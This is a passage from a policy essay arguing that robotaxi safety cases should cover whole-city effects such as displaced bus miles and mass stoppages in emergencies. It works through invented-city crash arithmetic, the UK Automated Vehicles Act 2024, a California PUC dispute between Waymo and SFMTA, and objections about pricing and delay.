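A million robotaxi miles cause one injury crash. If they all replace taxi miles, they prevent two, for a net gain of one. If they replace bus miles, they prevent only 0.1, which is 1.9 fewer than if they had replaced taxi miles. If they are new miles, they prevent none. When 20% of the miles replace bus miles and 5% are new, L is 0.48, just below the threshold. In the earlier example, 10 million of the 18 million miles replaced bus miles, so L was about 1.06 and the city ended up slightly worse off.

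With 1,000 answers, random error in b is only two or three percentage points. A bigger problem is that people may not know how they would otherwise have travelled. The company should weight the answers by distance, and the city should compare them with bus ticket sales.

The 97% in the second row is based on the tow crews' capacity of ten cars a day. At 97%, nine of 300 cars would be stuck. A fleet of 600 would need more than 98%, so the same software could pass at one size and fail at another. The company can run the drill with a few cars at a time on quiet roads, but this safer drill leaves out the effect of many stopped cars on each other.

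It would take about 133 taxis to drive the city's original 8 million taxi miles if each drove as far as a robotaxi, and the 80 taxis are 60% of that number. The last row uses stops rather than injury crashes because the fleet has only about 18 injury crashes a year, too few to compare crowded and quiet districts. Crowded districts also have more traffic, so the company would have to compare similar roads at similar times.

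The new case is longer and can fail in more ways, but a critic can see its weaknesses much more easily. If L reaches 0.7 and the fleet keeps growing, everyone can tell that someone has ignored the agreed action.

### Who should hold each duty

A duty does little good if its holder can't observe the problem or act on it, and no single party can do both for all five duties.

| Assumption | Manufacturer | Operator | City | National regulator |
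|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Has little influence | Provides trip data and obeys limits | Leads, through bus services and road charges | Gives the city the power to charge |
| Shared faults | Leads, because it designs how a car stops | Runs the drills | Says which roads must stay clear | Sets the minimum standard |
| Support | Reduces the need for help | Leads, because it employs the agents | Sets response times for emergency calls | Checks staffing and records |
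| Reserves | Has little influence | Helps to pay | Leads, because it knows what an emergency requires | Coordinates help between cities |
| Interaction | Shares test results | Reports stops and near misses | Reports what it sees on the street | Leads, because it can compare companies |

HORIBA MIRA's division covers the two middle rows of this work well, since it gives both the manufacturer and the operator a case to defend. It would also usefully let the regulator respond to a serious event with a legally binding notice that keeps the vehicles off certain roads, or stops them from driving after dusk, until the company has fixed the problem.

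The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a claim about the whole system. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with these vehicles than without them. The first aim concerns the component, and meeting it does not count as proof of the second under the Act.

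The Act makes one organisation responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and provides separate licences for operators of journeys with no responsible person on board. A taxi-like service under the Act's permit scheme needs the consent of local licensing authorities, and ministers must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities likely to be affected. Ministers must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, which makes them responsible for the claim about the whole country, since only they can examine it. But an aim that guides ministers is weaker than a threshold that obliges somebody to act, and "road safety" does not obviously include a lost bus route or a shortage of drivers in a storm.

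### The dispute in California

California's regulators have to decide how much of this to require. The Public Utilities Commission is revising its rules for driverless passenger services in proceeding R.25-08-013, and it asked companies and public agencies what it should learn from the blackout.

Waymo saw no need for new rules, since its cars had handled most dark signals correctly and it had already made changes to prevent another surge in requests. It also opposed having to file a new attestation whenever it changes its ODD in a way that materially affects its passenger safety plan. The commission had introduced the attestation to ensure that companies gained experience on Californian roads before carrying passengers, and Waymo argued that established operators already have that experience.

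SFMTA, writing also on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, replied that the details of one Saturday matter less than what a larger fleet might do in a larger emergency. The city admitted that it could not fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut using its own records. It asked for the number, duration and location of stoppages, which Waymo had reported to the commission in confidence. It also wanted cooperation to be mandatory, because in its experience companies work most closely with local agencies while they are waiting for a permit.

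Waymo has the better argument about the fault with dark traffic lights. A rule about it would have added little to the repairs the company had already made, and a rushed rule might have locked in one technical solution. But the city's case doesn't depend on that fault. Five months after the city's filing, robotaxis got stuck in the Fourth of July crowds for reasons unrelated to traffic lights. Experience on the road doesn't answer the point about expansion either, since a larger fleet can create conditions that no smaller fleet has encountered.

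The city's position is strongest on data. It can't judge whether an emergency plan would work without knowing where the cars stopped and for how long. A company may have good reasons to keep its software secret, but anyone passing can see a car that has stopped in a public street for an hour. The city has also offered to join the expert review that Waymo says it needs to interpret the stoppages.

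The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) is a proposal published on 4 September for a vote no earlier than 8 October. It covers five administrative topics (exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, disclosure of the ODD, airports, and vehicles built without driver controls) but not emergency planning. A later decision is to cover children who travel alone. The proceeding remains open, so the commission can still take up the city's request.

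### Objections

Critics can object that the scope of such a case has no clear limit. Robotaxis might affect bus routes, house prices, how much people walk, and eventually almost everything. A company that had to analyse every effect would never finish, and an opponent could always name another.

A size threshold can help the company decide which effects to include in the safety case. In the invented city, robotaxis that only replaced taxis would prevent eight injury crashes a year. The company could include any effect that the service might cause and that could plausibly change the total by at least a tenth of that, or 0.8 crashes. Moving 10 million miles from buses adds nine crashes, so it belongs in the case. If trucks drive 20,000 extra miles a year to supply the depot, at two crashes per million miles, they add 0.04 crashes, and the company can leave them out. Rare disasters count at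 their probability multiplied by their size. Many small effects could still add up, and nobody can estimate an effect they haven't thought of. The objection therefore limits the top claim to a stated list of effects, and no case can show that a city is safe in every respect.

Economists might object that no operator controls how much people travel, and that prices would manage the risk better than a safety case. Suppose, for illustration, that an injury crash costs society $200,000. The city could then charge 40 cents a mile for human-driven taxis, 20 cents for robotaxis and 2 cents per passenger for buses. Passengers would pay for the danger of their choice, and nobody would need to ask how they would otherwise have travelled. A charge on robotaxis alone would be worse, because it would discourage people from leaving the more dangerous human-driven taxis.

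This defeats part of the proposal. A robotaxi company should not have to guarantee the number of bus passengers, and the cap on growth in the first row of the rewritten case is unnecessary in a city with good road pricing. Many cities don't have such pricing, so they may still need a cap for now. A charge per mile also does nothing about 300 cars that stop together, because stopping adds no miles.

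The most serious objection is that if the machine is safer, delaying it leads to more deaths. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the state's permits as slow and bureaucratic. In the invented city, a six-month delay would lead to about four more injury crashes. If the cars were as much safer than human drivers as Waymo's record suggests, the figure would be about 12 over the same mileage.

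Whether that is worth it depends on what the delay achieves. In the earlier example, a faulty update has a 5% chance each year of causing 200 crashes, or an expected ten a year. If six months of preparation halved that chance, it would prevent an expected five crashes a year and make up for the four within ten months. At Waymo's rates, making up for the delay would take about two and a half years. If the six months produced only paperwork, they would not make up for any of those crashes.

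The objection rules out requiring proof of all five claims before the first car carries a passenger, which would also be impossible because a service that hasn't launched has no passengers to survey. The objection is much weaker against a conditional launch. The company could run the connection drill on a test track while it waits for its ordinary permits, start with 100 cars, and collect the other measurements in service. Holding the fleet at 100 for six months would still forgo up to two thirds of the benefit, or nearly three prevented crashes, so a regulator should remove the limit as soon as the evidence allows.

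Finally, nobody has applied this test to human drivers. No city asked its first taxi company to prove that it would not harm the trams, and private cars have changed cities far more than robotaxis have. It would be unfair, and probably dangerous, to impose rules on robotaxis that don't apply to human-driven cars, since robotaxis are safer.

The objection is right about travel demand, which is another reason to charge every vehicle for the harm it does. But cities have also restricted human-driven services. New York has limited the number of its taxis since 1937 and capped new ride-hailing licences in 2018. The objection also fails for the duties on shared faults and remote support, because human drivers never posed the dangers those duties address.
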